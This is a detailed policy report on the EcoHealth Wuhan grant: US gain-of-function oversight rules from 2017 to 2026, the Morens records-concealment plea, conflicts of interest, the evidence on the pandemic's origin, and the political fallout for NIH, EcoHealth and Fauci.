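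EcoHealth also knew much more about the experiments than NIAID did. NIAID based its ruling on the original application and EcoHealth's explanations, so a grantee that was too optimistic about its own work could pass that optimism on to its funder without bad faith on either side. NIAID raised the question itself, put the grant on the agenda of an internal meeting on risky research, and added a condition that EcoHealth had volunteered. Scientists close to a project are often best able to predict its results, but someone outside NIAID should have checked their prediction.

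The pattern recurred in 2020 with EcoHealth's grant for research on new viruses in Southeast Asia. On 30 April, six days after NIH had terminated the Wuhan grant, NIAID staff noticed that the new application might involve enhanced pathogens. They asked EcoHealth about it on 1 May, received an answer on 5 May and decided on 7 May that the framework did not apply. They thought this might change, so they added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and notify them if it produced certain results. They did not send the application to NIAID's own committee or to HHS, even though EcoHealth was by then at the centre of a national controversy.

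GAO has five elements of effective oversight, which it has also applied to nuclear safety and to oil and gas. One is independence, which means that the overseer should be structurally separate from the organisation it oversees. NIAID was separate from EcoHealth, but it also sponsored the research, and sponsors want their projects to succeed.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

The Biden administration issued a replacement policy in May 2024, partly because of concern about the Wuhan studies, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy subjected more experiments to special review, though fewer than an earlier draft that had alarmed many scientists would have. It also combined the rules for dual-use research of concern with those for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

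Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of The New York Times. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. The policy still relied mainly on research institutions and their funders to identify dangerous work, so it did more to address the vague definitions than the conflict of interest.

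The 2024 US policy for overseeing risky biological research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it.

The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" by its results. It listed seven:

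- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

An experiment that sought or achieved any of these was covered if it could also have significant consequences for society. Trump told agencies to stop funding this work in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. He also told them to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready, and to report any exceptions to the White House science office. NIH suspended projects in June 2025.

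Experts welcomed the order's intention more than its wording, which several thought was so vague and broad that it might stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the White House took more than 14 months. During that time, researchers with suspended projects had no final rules to guide them in redesigning their work.

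### The July 2026 policy

The U.S. government issued the new rules on 28 July 2026 in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They replace the 2024 policy and the White House guidance behind the P3CO framework. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called them the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

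The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes now include making animals or plants more susceptible to disease. Work that only has the potential to produce one of them can still receive funding after an outside review. The policy defines that potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This definition partly answers GAO's complaint about "reasonably anticipated", although experts may disagree about what is trivial. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

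Researchers still make the first judgement, but they must now put it in writing. Their institution needs a review panel of at least five qualified members without conflicts of interest, and an official who certifies that each application is truthful. The funding agency checks these statements and looks for dangerous work that applicants have missed. A single government-wide body then reviews the borderline projects. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declared their work not dangerous. Such audits might have caught a case like EcoHealth's, because the old system had no routine outside check on a decision that the rules did not apply.

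The "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its official name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and the agency that makes the award does not have to follow its recommendations. But its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must report publicly on its recommendations every year. It is still a clear improvement on an exchange of letters between NIAID and EcoHealth.

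The policy also sets a deadline for "immediate" reporting, which EcoHealth did not have. A researcher whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A researcher or institution can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report such work. But the policy has no numerical threshold like EcoHealth's tenfold limit, so researchers must judge for themselves whether their work qualifies. Agencies could fix this by setting numerical thresholds for individual projects, as NIAID did in 2016.

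Scientists were again divided. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. ASM (2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

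GAO's 2026 report, which drew on published literature and interviews with eight experts, found that gain-of-function research of concern had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. It found broad agreement that the research posed safety and security risks, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. These findings support strict review of the most dangerous experiments more strongly than they support a definition that also covers much safer work.

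The policy's strictness will depend on the agencies' guidance, which they had 120 days to publish. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. The projects NIH has flagged stay on hold until it has its own requirements in place, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

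The definition would no longer affect whether a project like EcoHealth's in Wuhan could get federal money. The 2025 order ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, and for other life-science research there that could reasonably pose a threat. The 2026 policy bars federal money for any life-science research in those countries. It would rule out the grant's interviews and bat sampling as well as the disputed experiments, although the fieldwork had the strongest reason to be done in China.

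## Hidden records and undeclared interests

In the criminal case that came out of the grant, prosecutors accused David Morens, a doctor who advised NIAID's director from 2006 to 2022, of secretly helping EcoHealth and hiding the emails. They did not accuse him of any part in the Wuhan experiments, and the alleged conduct would have been a crime even if every experiment had been safe.

### The move to private email

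The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. The law only works if officials keep the records. An official who sends a message about government business from a personal account must copy it to an official account or forward it there within 20 days. NIH generally kept staff emails for seven years, and it could not destroy requested emails until it had dealt with the request.

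The indictment, *United States of America v. David M. Morens* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), sets out the emails and describes two alleged co-conspirators without naming them. Co-Conspirator 1 ran a New York nonprofit until January 2025, led the bat coronavirus grant, and was the only American on a World Health Organization (WHO) mission to China. That description matches Daszak, and The Washington Times (2026) names him. Co-Conspirator 2 is a physician and professor whose institution also received NIH money. Prosecutors had charged neither when the indictment became public, according to Scientific American's *DOJ indicts former Fauci adviser David Morens*. Daszak still faced no charges in August 2026, so he has had no trial at which to answer these allegations.

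At first Morens and Daszak wrote to each other openly. In January 2020 Morens used his NIH account to ask Daszak whether he had any inside information about the new virus. Later that month Morens passed Daszak's notes on the grant to "Senior NIAID Official 1", whose description points to Fauci. Prosecutors have not charged Fauci in the case.

The secrecy began when NIH terminated the grant on 24 April 2020. The next day Morens forwarded the discussion to his Gmail account and asked the other two to reply there. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, had filed a records request three days earlier, and Science magazine filed one on 28 April. By the end of 2022, NIAID had received hundreds of requests about COVID-19, many for communications involving Morens, Daszak or EcoHealth.

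Money was also at stake. Co-Conspirator 2 urged Daszak to challenge the termination, but to wait until another EcoHealth grant, worth more than $7 million, had come through. NIH awarded that grant in the summer.

The three were frank about what they were doing. Daszak wrote in November 2020 that he was using the Gmail address to keep Morens out of the "target" of records requests. In February 2021 Morens wrote that NIAID's "foia lady" had taught him to make emails disappear after a request arrived but before the search began. He had made a similar claim about the records officer in May 2020, which prosecutors say was false. In October 2021 he learned that NIH had captured every email he had sent or received since 1998, including deleted ones.

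Morens apparently invented advice from a colleague, so his emails are poor evidence of what other people knew. He told Daszak in April 2020 that the senior official was "aware" and that people at NIH were trying to limit the damage. That may be true, or it may be an adviser exaggerating his influence to a friend.

### What Morens admitted

In April 2026, a grand jury indicted Morens on one count of conspiracy, two of destroying or falsifying records and two of concealing them. Each count of destroying or falsifying records carried up to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic*. On 18 August he pleaded guilty to conspiracy, which carries up to five years.

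According to the Justice Department's statement on the plea, which appears in Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty to Charges*, Morens and the others agreed in writing to hide their communications because they expected records requests. They used his Gmail account to share non-public NIH information, discuss how to get NIH to fund EcoHealth, edit EcoHealth's letters to NIH's leaders, and pass information to the senior official. They also wanted to restore the grant and counter the claim that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory.

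Morens had earlier denied to Congress that he used personal email to evade transparency laws, the Associated Press reported. The judge set sentencing for 12 November 2026, and news outlets do not appear to have reported the outcome by early December.

Morens also admitted conspiring with Daszak over illegal gratuities. An illegal gratuity is a reward for an official act, and prosecutors don't have to prove that it changed what the official did. In June 2020 Daszak sent two bottles of red wine to Morens's home, with a note thanking him for his "behind-the-scenes shenanigans". Daszak later suggested there might be meals at Michelin-starred restaurants. Morens replied that he would now have to do something to deserve the wine, and mentioned a scientific commentary in support of Daszak's work. The indictment lists the commentary among things Morens had already done, but the plea statement treats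 it as something he could do in return, which makes the wine look less like thanks between friends and more like a purchase.

FBI director Kash Patel said that Morens had received "kickbacks". Morens did ask Daszak by email whether he would get a kickback from the new grant, and Daszak replied that it would start with five more years of records requests. The exchange reads like a joke. The wine is the only gift that prosecutors say Morens received.

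The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, went further and said that the group had falsified records to suppress alternative theories of the pandemic's origin. Morens's plea shows that the group secretly campaigned against the laboratory theory, but not that any of them believed the theory. Even The Bureau's *Former Senior Adviser in Fauci’s Institute Admits COVID-Records Conspiracy*, which is sympathetic to the theory, says that the admission does not prove a leak.

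### Helping EcoHealth answer NIH

The concealment most directly damaged NIH's own inquiries. Morens worked for NIH while helping EcoHealth write its answers to the agency's questions.

In March 2021, while employed by NIH, he edited Daszak's reply to two NIH letters about the grant, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. NIH had asked for an outside inspection of the Wuhan laboratory and for its biosafety reports. He suggested adding assurances that the laboratory met international safety standards, that its lead staff had trained in the United States, and that only one person was known to have raised safety concerns. EcoHealth sent the reply with his edits on 11 April and did not mention his help.

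Morens helped again that October, when NIH accused EcoHealth of breaking its reporting rules. By then he was worried that his government phone might expose even his Gmail messages, so he gave his suggestions to Co-Conspirator 2 by telephone. He wanted a more detailed timeline, and he wanted to be sure that NIH's programme manager for the grant was "on board", because that official would certainly face questions. He also suggested that Daszak explain that NIH's computer system had shut EcoHealth out when it tried to file the overdue Year 5 report.

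EcoHealth's letter of 26 October included that explanation. The auditors later found no record that EcoHealth had told NIH about a problem with the website in 2019. Morens may only have been telling Daszak to spell out something that had really happened, so his part in the letter does not prove that the lockout was invented. But NIH had to judge the explanation without knowing that one of its own officials had proposed it.

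### Daszak's competing interests

Daszak had joined the public argument about the virus's origin before Morens changed email accounts. On 19 February 2020 The Lancet, a British medical journal, published a letter from 27 scientists, including Daszak, in support of their colleagues in China. They condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and declared no competing interests. That November the campaign group U.S. Right to Know published emails, obtained through records requests, which revealed that Daszak had drafted the letter and helped organise it.

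EcoHealth had paid the Wuhan institute for five years, and a laboratory origin would have been disastrous for it. Specialists knew about the link because the partners had published papers together, but an ordinary doctor reading The Lancet could not have known that the letter's organiser had so much to lose. In June 2021, 16 months after the letter appeared, the journal published an addendum with a much fuller statement from Daszak, which described EcoHealth's work in China, including making some altered bat coronaviruses.

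A scientist with a competing interest can still be right, and Daszak's knowledge of Chinese bat viruses was a good reason to ask for his opinion, but a much weaker reason to make him an investigator. He joined the WHO mission that visited China in January 2021 to study the origin of the virus, and led a task force on the same question for The Lancet's COVID-19 commission. Both groups had to consider whether the virus might have come from a laboratory that his organisation had funded.

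Daszak was also trying to get the grant back. While in China, he asked Morens to tell the senior official that working with Chinese scientists was the only way to protect the world from the next such virus. The WHO team ended its visit in early February by telling reporters that a laboratory origin was extremely unlikely. On 16 February Daszak wrote that he hoped Morens "might whisper" in the official's ear about reinstating the grant.

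In March 2021 Daszak put Morens in touch with a Nobel laureate who was speaking out about political interference in research funding, then left the conversation "because of my clear conflict of interest". But he did not step aside from the Lancet commission's work on the origins of the virus until June. The commission's chair, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, disbanded its origins task force in September.

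Morens's commentary had a similar defect. He wrote to Daszak in May 2020 that they wanted to keep "any fingerprints" of Daszak, EcoHealth and their grant colleagues off an article he was drafting. That July he submitted a commentary arguing for a natural origin to the American Journal of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene, which published it. The Washington Times reports that Fauci cited it widely. Prosecutors allege that the group kept Daszak's name off such articles to create an appearance of disinterested scientific agreement and to avoid declaring competing interests. If so, this was worse than an incomplete disclosure form, because readers had no way to discover the interest.

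### The DEFUSE proposal

In March 2018 EcoHealth asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, for about $14 million for a project called DEFUSE. The Wuhan institute was one of several partners. The partners proposed to survey coronaviruses in bats in southern China, run laboratory tests, some on altered viruses, to judge which threatened people, and try immunising the bats. DARPA rejected the proposal, partly because the applicants had not properly addressed the risks of gain-of-function research.

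The public heard about DEFUSE in September 2021, when DRASTIC, a loose group of online investigators, published the documents. Critics pointed out that one of the planned changes resembled an unusual feature of SARS-CoV-2. That made the proposal central to the argument for a laboratory origin, but the proposal is weak evidence by itself. No public evidence shows that anyone did the work after DARPA refused to pay for it, and most rejected proposals are never carried out. A laboratory can sometimes do part of a rejected project with other money, though, and outsiders cannot rule that out without the Wuhan institute's records.

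The proposal did more obvious harm to trust in Daszak. Scientists do not normally publish their failed grant applications, so EcoHealth's silence in 2018 was not unusual. But by January 2021 Daszak was investigating the origin of the pandemic in Wuhan, where one of the DEFUSE partners was based. He could have published the proposal then and explained that the project had never gone ahead. Instead it became public through a leak, and many people assumed he had hidden it because it was incriminating.

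### How far the attacks explain the secrecy

The people involved had good reason to feel under attack. Morens told members of a medical society in May 2020 that Daszak was facing "orchestrated death threats". NIH had terminated the grant over an allegation that nobody had proved. Anyone in that position might want to write to friends where hostile strangers could not read the messages.

The prosecution is also part of a political fight. Axios' *Trump admin revives COVID origins debate with indictment* (2026) noted that the case could help the administration justify its overhaul of the health agencies and give Republicans a theme for the midterm elections. Well before the indictment, a White House website had accused Morens of "likely" lying to Congress. KFF Health News' *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026) describes a wider increase in arrests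 and public condemnation of federal scientists who study viruses.

*Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (Carlson and Stein, 2026) quotes two outside views. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the criminal prosecution of scientists "a classic authoritarian tactic", though she would not discuss Morens specifically. Robert Fisher, a Boston lawyer not involved in the case, thought the charges looked solid. Both could be right, since Morens admitted the conduct but the government may still have had political reasons for pursuing him.

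Threats justify keeping some things private, such as a home address or travel plans, and FOIA has exemptions for personal privacy and for some internal deliberations. But a FOIA officer decides whether those exemptions apply, and Morens took that decision away from the officer by moving government business to Gmail. He could have asked NIH for protection or legal help instead.

The emails also suggest that the group feared embarrassment at least as much as violence. In October 2021 Daszak went through about 60 old messages that NIH might have to release and imagined the headlines. One was "Powerful cabal of scientists from within NIH helped draft anti lab-leak narrative". Another was that he had suspected the Wuhan institute of continuing gain-of-function work outside the NIH grant. The indictment does not make clear whether he suspected this or only expected reporters to read an email that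 way. Either way, NIH was investigating the laboratory at the time and would have wanted to know. Fear of attack also does not explain the gift of wine, or why EcoHealth kept Morens's editing from NIH.

The defence that scientists need to talk privately is stronger for those outside government. In March 2020 the biologist Kristian Andersen and four colleagues published *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, which said they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul released private messages between Andersen and three of his co-authors. The Bureau quotes Andersen telling the others in June 2020 that he had less confidence in that statement and found the two origins "equally probable".

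Researchers often have doubts after they publish, and they usually discuss them with co-authors first. Andersen had no duty to keep his messages for the public, and he later co-wrote studies that supported a natural origin at a Wuhan market. Still, people who relied on the paper in the summer of 2020 were relying on a firmer conclusion than its lead author then held. A short published note about his doubts would have helped them and done much less damage than the release of his messages six years later.

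### How earlier silences came to look guilty

Many of the gaps in the public record had ordinary explanations when they arose. EcoHealth blamed its accountants for the missing subaward data. Scientists rarely publicise rejected proposals, and people who write letters to medical journals often take a narrow view of what counts as a competing interest. Few people would have seen a pattern in these gaps in early 2020.

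The public began to see a pattern of concealment because the information came out piece by piece, usually from someone other than the people it concerned. Campaigners obtained the emails about the Lancet letter, and online investigators published DEFUSE. House Republicans examined Morens's emails before prosecutors did. Each time, the public learned a new fact and also learned that someone had known it and kept quiet. U.S. Right to Know's *Indictment of Fauci adviser shines new light* presents the charges against Morens as part of years of efforts to subvert public records laws.

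It is reasonable to trust people less after learning that they hid something. NIH would have been right to look again at EcoHealth's account of the late report once it knew who had helped write that account. The same reasoning is much weaker for the laboratory in Wuhan. Morens had no control over the institute's notebooks, and his emails about an American grant do little to explain why Chinese scientists withheld them. But many people who had learned that American officials and scientists hid records about the grant took the missing notebooks as part of the same concealment.

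Daszak and Morens had moved to Gmail to avoid giving their opponents material. If they had stayed on NIH's system, reporters would probably have found some awkward emails in which an official took a grantee's side. Hiding the emails made EcoHealth's innocent explanations hard to believe, including those that were probably true.

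## How a research grant became a political liability

The grant became a liability in Washington before anyone had good evidence about where the virus came from. Republicans and Democrats later agreed on many of EcoHealth's failings, but how serious people consider those failings usually depends on what they believe about the pandemic's origin.

### The evidence on the virus's origin

According to the natural explanation, a bat virus infected other animals, traders brought some of them to Wuhan, and the virus spread from them to people, most likely at the city's Huanan Seafood Market. The laboratory explanation has several versions. A researcher might have caught a wild virus while collecting or handling samples, or one that colleagues had altered. Only the last version involves gain-of-function research.

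In December 2019, many of the first known patients lived near the market, including some with no known link to it. Chinese investigators later found the virus on swabs from the market. Some swabs from stalls that sold wildlife also held genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the virus. This is good evidence that animals capable of carrying the virus were at the market. But nobody has found an infected one, and the live wild mammals were gone before investigators could test them. Infected shoppers or traders could also have left the virus there, and doctors may have missed early patients elsewhere because they were looking for people with ties to the market.

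Newer genetic research also favours a natural origin. In May 2025 Pekar and colleagues reported in the journal Cell that the virus's closest bat ancestors had circulated in western China and northern Laos only a few years before the pandemic. Bats could not have carried the virus to Wuhan in that time, so the researchers suggested that the wildlife trade had. In Cell in March 2026, Havens and colleagues described looking for traces that growth in a laboratory can leave in a virus's evolution. They found them in the influenza strain that reappeared in 1977, possibly through a vaccine trial, but not in SARS-CoV-2.

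The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which has defended Daszak, overstates the case by calling these studies "decisive". Scientists from Wuhan collected samples from bats in southern China and brought them back to Wuhan, so the distance rules out bats, but not researchers, as the carriers. A search for signs of laboratory growth would also miss a wild virus that escaped soon after someone collected it.

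The evidence for a laboratory accident is mostly circumstantial. The pandemic began in a city with a leading laboratory for SARS-like viruses, far from the bats that carry the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2. *White House reignites COVID-19 lab leak debate with explosive claims against Fauci* (Khollam, 2026) summarises other arguments that the White House added in July 2026. They include inadequate biosafety at the institute, researchers who fell ill months before the market outbreak, a feature of the virus that the White House says does not occur in nature, and a single introduction into humans.

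These arguments vary in strength. The unusual feature is presumably the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that helps the virus enter human cells. The closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 lack it, but some more distant coronaviruses, including MERS, have one. In 2023, US intelligence agencies concluded that the reports of sick researchers supported neither explanation, because the symptoms could have had other causes. Scientists who favour the market explanation also dispute that the virus was introduced only once, because they think two early genetic lineages probably came from separate jumps from animals.

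In May 2020, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, concluded that the Wuhan institute had all the conditions necessary for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. That makes an accident more plausible, but many laboratories have the conditions for an accident and never start an epidemic.

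KFF Health News reported in July 2026 that most virus experts think the best evidence points to the market. Zeteo (2026) goes further and calls the evidence inconsistent with a laboratory leak. That claim is hard to defend while the institute's records are missing, because they are the most likely place to find evidence of an accident.

### What the intelligence agencies and WHO concluded

US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the virus, and most hold their views with low confidence. They use that term when the information is thin, fragmentary or hard to verify.

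| Body | Origin it considers more likely | Stated confidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate | 2021, repeated in 2023 |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low | 2023 |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low | January 2025 |
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low | 2021, repeated in 2023 |
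| WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens | Spillover from animals | No formal level; not conclusive | June 2025 |

The CIA had been undecided, and it still considered both explanations plausible after it changed its position. Almost all the agencies judged in 2023 that the virus was not genetically engineered. An agency can therefore lean towards a laboratory accident without blaming the kind of experiment that made the EcoHealth grant controversial.

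WHO's advisory group said the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information the group had requested. The missing material included hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about biosafety at the city's laboratories.

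The US government's public position then hardened. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released declassified documents on 18 June 2026, shortly before she left the post, according to Statement's *What the Fauci Files Really Show*. A summary in her office's *Press Releases 2026* (ODNI, 2026) calls the NIH-funded work in Wuhan "widely viewed" as the source of a leak that started the pandemic. "Widely viewed" is not a confidence level, and most virus experts do not hold this view. DiResta's *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026) calls the release a case study in politicising intelligence. KFF Health News also found no new evidence in the documents that the laboratory had released the virus.

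### From a suspicion to a terminated grant

The grant was politically hard to defend wherever the virus came from, because the laboratory was in the city where the pandemic began and NIH had helped pay for its work. Once the institute stopped answering questions, nobody in the United States could show that the work was harmless. Better evidence that the pandemic began at the market would have weakened the suspicion, but the laboratory's notebooks would still have been unavailable.

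On 17 April 2020 a reporter asked President Trump why the United States had given $3.7 million to the Wuhan laboratory. That was roughly the total for the EcoHealth project, and about six times what the laboratory had received from it. Trump replied that his administration would end the grant very quickly. KFF Health News reports that he personally ordered an end to Daszak's funding.

NIH wrote to EcoHealth two days later. It said it was reviewing allegations that the Wuhan institute had released the virus, and told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute, according to HHS. On 24 April, without a finding from that review, NIH terminated the entire grant "for convenience". It cited its discretion over whether to award a grant and how much to pay, which is different from ending a grant already under way.

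The HHS Office of Inspector General later found the termination improper. Federal rules let an agency end a grant for specific reasons, such as a breach of its terms, but not for convenience. NIH also failed to give EcoHealth the required information about how to appeal. EcoHealth's lawyers appealed anyway on 22 May. The same month, 77 American Nobel laureates asked the government to review the decision.

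NIH reversed the termination on 8 July, but suspended the grant in the same letter. This time it relied on its powers to enforce grant rules and protect public health, and cited reports of serious biosafety problems at the Wuhan institute. It also set the conditions described earlier, including an outside inspection of the laboratory. EcoHealth said the letter was not "a good faith effort to understand the nature of our ongoing research", The Scientist reported.

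The suspension had a better legal basis than the termination, but NIH had overlooked a simpler ground for action, EcoHealth's overdue Year 5 report. In April 2020 the agency could have asked for that report and imposed ordinary penalties if EcoHealth failed to produce it. NIH instead started with an unproven allegation about the pandemic, which gave EcoHealth a legitimate grievance and made the agency's later, better-founded demands look like part of a political attack.

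NIH's other decisions that summer were hard to reconcile with the suspension. In August it awarded EcoHealth a new grant as part of a research network on emerging viruses. NIH could reasonably have considered this work safer because it did not depend on the Wuhan institute. But if NIH thought EcoHealth itself was unfit to manage public money, it should not have awarded the grant.

### The House inquiry and the end of EcoHealth

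After Republicans won control of the House of Representatives, its Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic examined EcoHealth's records and questioned its staff. Daszak testified publicly on 1 May 2024, the day the subcommittee's Republican staff published their interim report on EcoHealth. The subcommittee's chairman, Brad Wenstrup, accused him and EcoHealth of systemic disregard for oversight, according to *In time, history will judge that these hearings* (Mateus, 2025), an interview with Daszak.

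The Democratic staff also published a report that month, in which they rejected the idea that EcoHealth had caused the pandemic but accused it of "questionable professional conduct". That position was more careful than the ones either side usually took in public. It left Daszak with almost no defenders in Congress, because even Democrats who rejected the Republican account of the pandemic had no reason to excuse late reports or incomplete disclosures.

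HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding on 15 May and suspended Daszak six days later. HHS's first memorandum relied on a broad legal ground, which covers any cause serious enough to affect whether an organisation is responsible enough to receive federal money. The suspension applied to all of EcoHealth's work, so the organisation could no longer count on three other NIH grants, whose records were part of HHS's evidence.

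The timing suggests the hearing prompted HHS to act. Of the 30 documents HHS listed as evidence in May 2024, 28 were from September 2023 or earlier. The department had known for more than a year about the late report, the disputed experiment and the missing notebooks, and during that time NIH had revived the grant. The breaches were real and well documented, but public pressure probably determined when HHS punished them.

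EcoHealth contested the case for eight months. In September 2024 it and Daszak proposed an administrative agreement, under which an organisation typically accepts extra supervision and keeps its eligibility for federal money. HHS instead debarred both for five years on 17 January 2025. House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) credited the decision to evidence that the subcommittee had uncovered. It also quoted HHS's reason for debarring Daszak, which was to protect the government's "business interests". Legally, debarment is meant to protect the government from unreliable recipients, not to punish them, but the effect on an organisation that depends on federal grants is much the same.

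EcoHealth dismissed Daszak on 6 January, before the final decision. In a lawsuit against EcoHealth, Daszak says he was told to fire dozens of employees and then lost his own job on a video call, according to The Disinformation Chronicle, a newsletter critical of him. EcoHealth had ceased operations by April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *EcoHealth Alliance*. Daszak and former colleagues started a new nonprofit, Nature.Health.Global, that month.

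EcoHealth may still face legal risk. In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *Ecohealth Alliance Faces Criminal DOJ Probe After Funding Risky Wuhan Lab Research* reported that the Justice Department was investigating the organization, but its source was the House report, and it is unclear when the investigation began or whether it is still active.

### Fauci's testimony, pardon and contempt vote

The dispute over Anthony Fauci began over the definition of gain-of-function research. In May 2021 he told Senator Rand Paul that NIH had never funded such research at the Wuhan institute. Paul accused him of lying and asked the Justice Department to investigate. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, gave the House subcommittee a clearer answer in May 2024. He said NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense, but not the kind that the government's special rules covered.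 If Fauci had made the same distinction three years earlier, Paul would have had much less reason to call him a liar.

Before leaving office in January 2025, President Joe Biden pardoned Fauci for any federal offences between 1 January 2014 and 19 January 2025, to protect him from politically motivated prosecution. The dates cover almost the whole history of the grant, Fauci's earlier testimony and his testimony in 2024. Gabbard's main accusation, in ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, is that he lied under oath in 2024 when he denied taking part in discussions with intelligence officials about viral research.

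Paul, who now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, summoned Fauci to testify on 29 July 2026. He had released Fauci's private diary a few days earlier. CIDRAP's *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment during congressional hearing* reports that Paul asked Fauci to admit that funding dangerous research in China had been a mistake, and to help design safeguards. Fauci instead invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, more than 100 times in about three hours. Paul had security remove Fauci's lawyer when he tried to speak.

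The committee voted 8–5 on 6 August to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026) reported that Paul planned to bypass the usual full Senate vote and send the resolution to Vice President J.D. Vance for certification. The resolution was unlikely to get the 60 votes it would have needed in the Senate. Democrats questioned whether a referral without a full Senate vote would be valid.

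Paul argued that Fauci's pardon left him with nothing to fear from telling the truth. But the Associated Press's *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt for refusing to answer* (2026) explains that the pardon does not protect Fauci from state charges or cover false statements made after it. The Trump administration has also questioned whether Biden's pardons are valid, because Biden's staff often used a machine to sign documents.

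Fauci probably has strong legal grounds for invoking the Fifth Amendment, but his public explanation focused on the weaker part of them. He said Paul wanted to trap him into saying something prosecutors could use. The amendment mainly protects people from revealing past crimes, so fear of a new perjury charge is a doubtful reason to invoke it. Possible state charges and the challenge to his pardon are better reasons. Florida's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of the hearing.

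Legal experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that they saw other obstacles to a contempt case (Abernethy and Jacobson, 2026, *Dr. Anthony Fauci has testified before Congress numerous times*). Paul had said in 2024 that Fauci should go to prison, and Frank Bowman, an emeritus law professor, asked how a prosecutor could then argue that Fauci had no reason to fear prosecution. Two former Trump aides, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, were convicted of contempt, but they had refused to appear before Congress at all.

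Congress could also have offered Fauci immunity and then compelled him to answer. Bradley Moss, a lawyer, doubted it would make the offer, because he thought the hearings were about headlines. The offer would have been a good test of whether the committee wanted the facts about Wuhan more than it wanted a prosecution.

The decision whether to charge Anthony Fauci rests with Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, or with a grand jury if she uses one, according to The New York Sun's *Fauci Contempt Referral Easier Said Than Done*. Officials' doubts had stalled the case by 27 August, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026). The Justice Department had still not decided by 21 September, when Brandenburg (2026) argued in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department* that a prosecution would be a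 sham. It appears that Fauci had not been charged by early December.

### Public opinion

In March 2020, the Pew Research Center surveyed 8,914 American adults and found that 43 per cent thought the virus had come about naturally, while 29 per cent thought someone had made it in a laboratory, most of them believing this was deliberate. In July 2026, KFF Health News reported that surveys showed most Americans believed the laboratory-leak theory. The change is large, but the surveys asked different questions, and a person can believe in an accidental leak without believing that anyone made the virus.

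Trust in scientists fell much less. In April 2020, 87 per cent of the 10,139 adults Pew surveyed had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. In October 2024, 76 per cent of 9,593 adults did, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans. Arguments about lockdowns and vaccines probably account for some of the decline, so these figures do not measure the damage done by the Wuhan affair alone.

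Many Americans seem to believe that research may have caused the pandemic but still trust scientists in general. A politician risks little with these voters by attacking a particular scientist over Wuhan. Daszak told KFF Health News that public belief in the theory makes it politically expedient to target scientists who do this kind of work.

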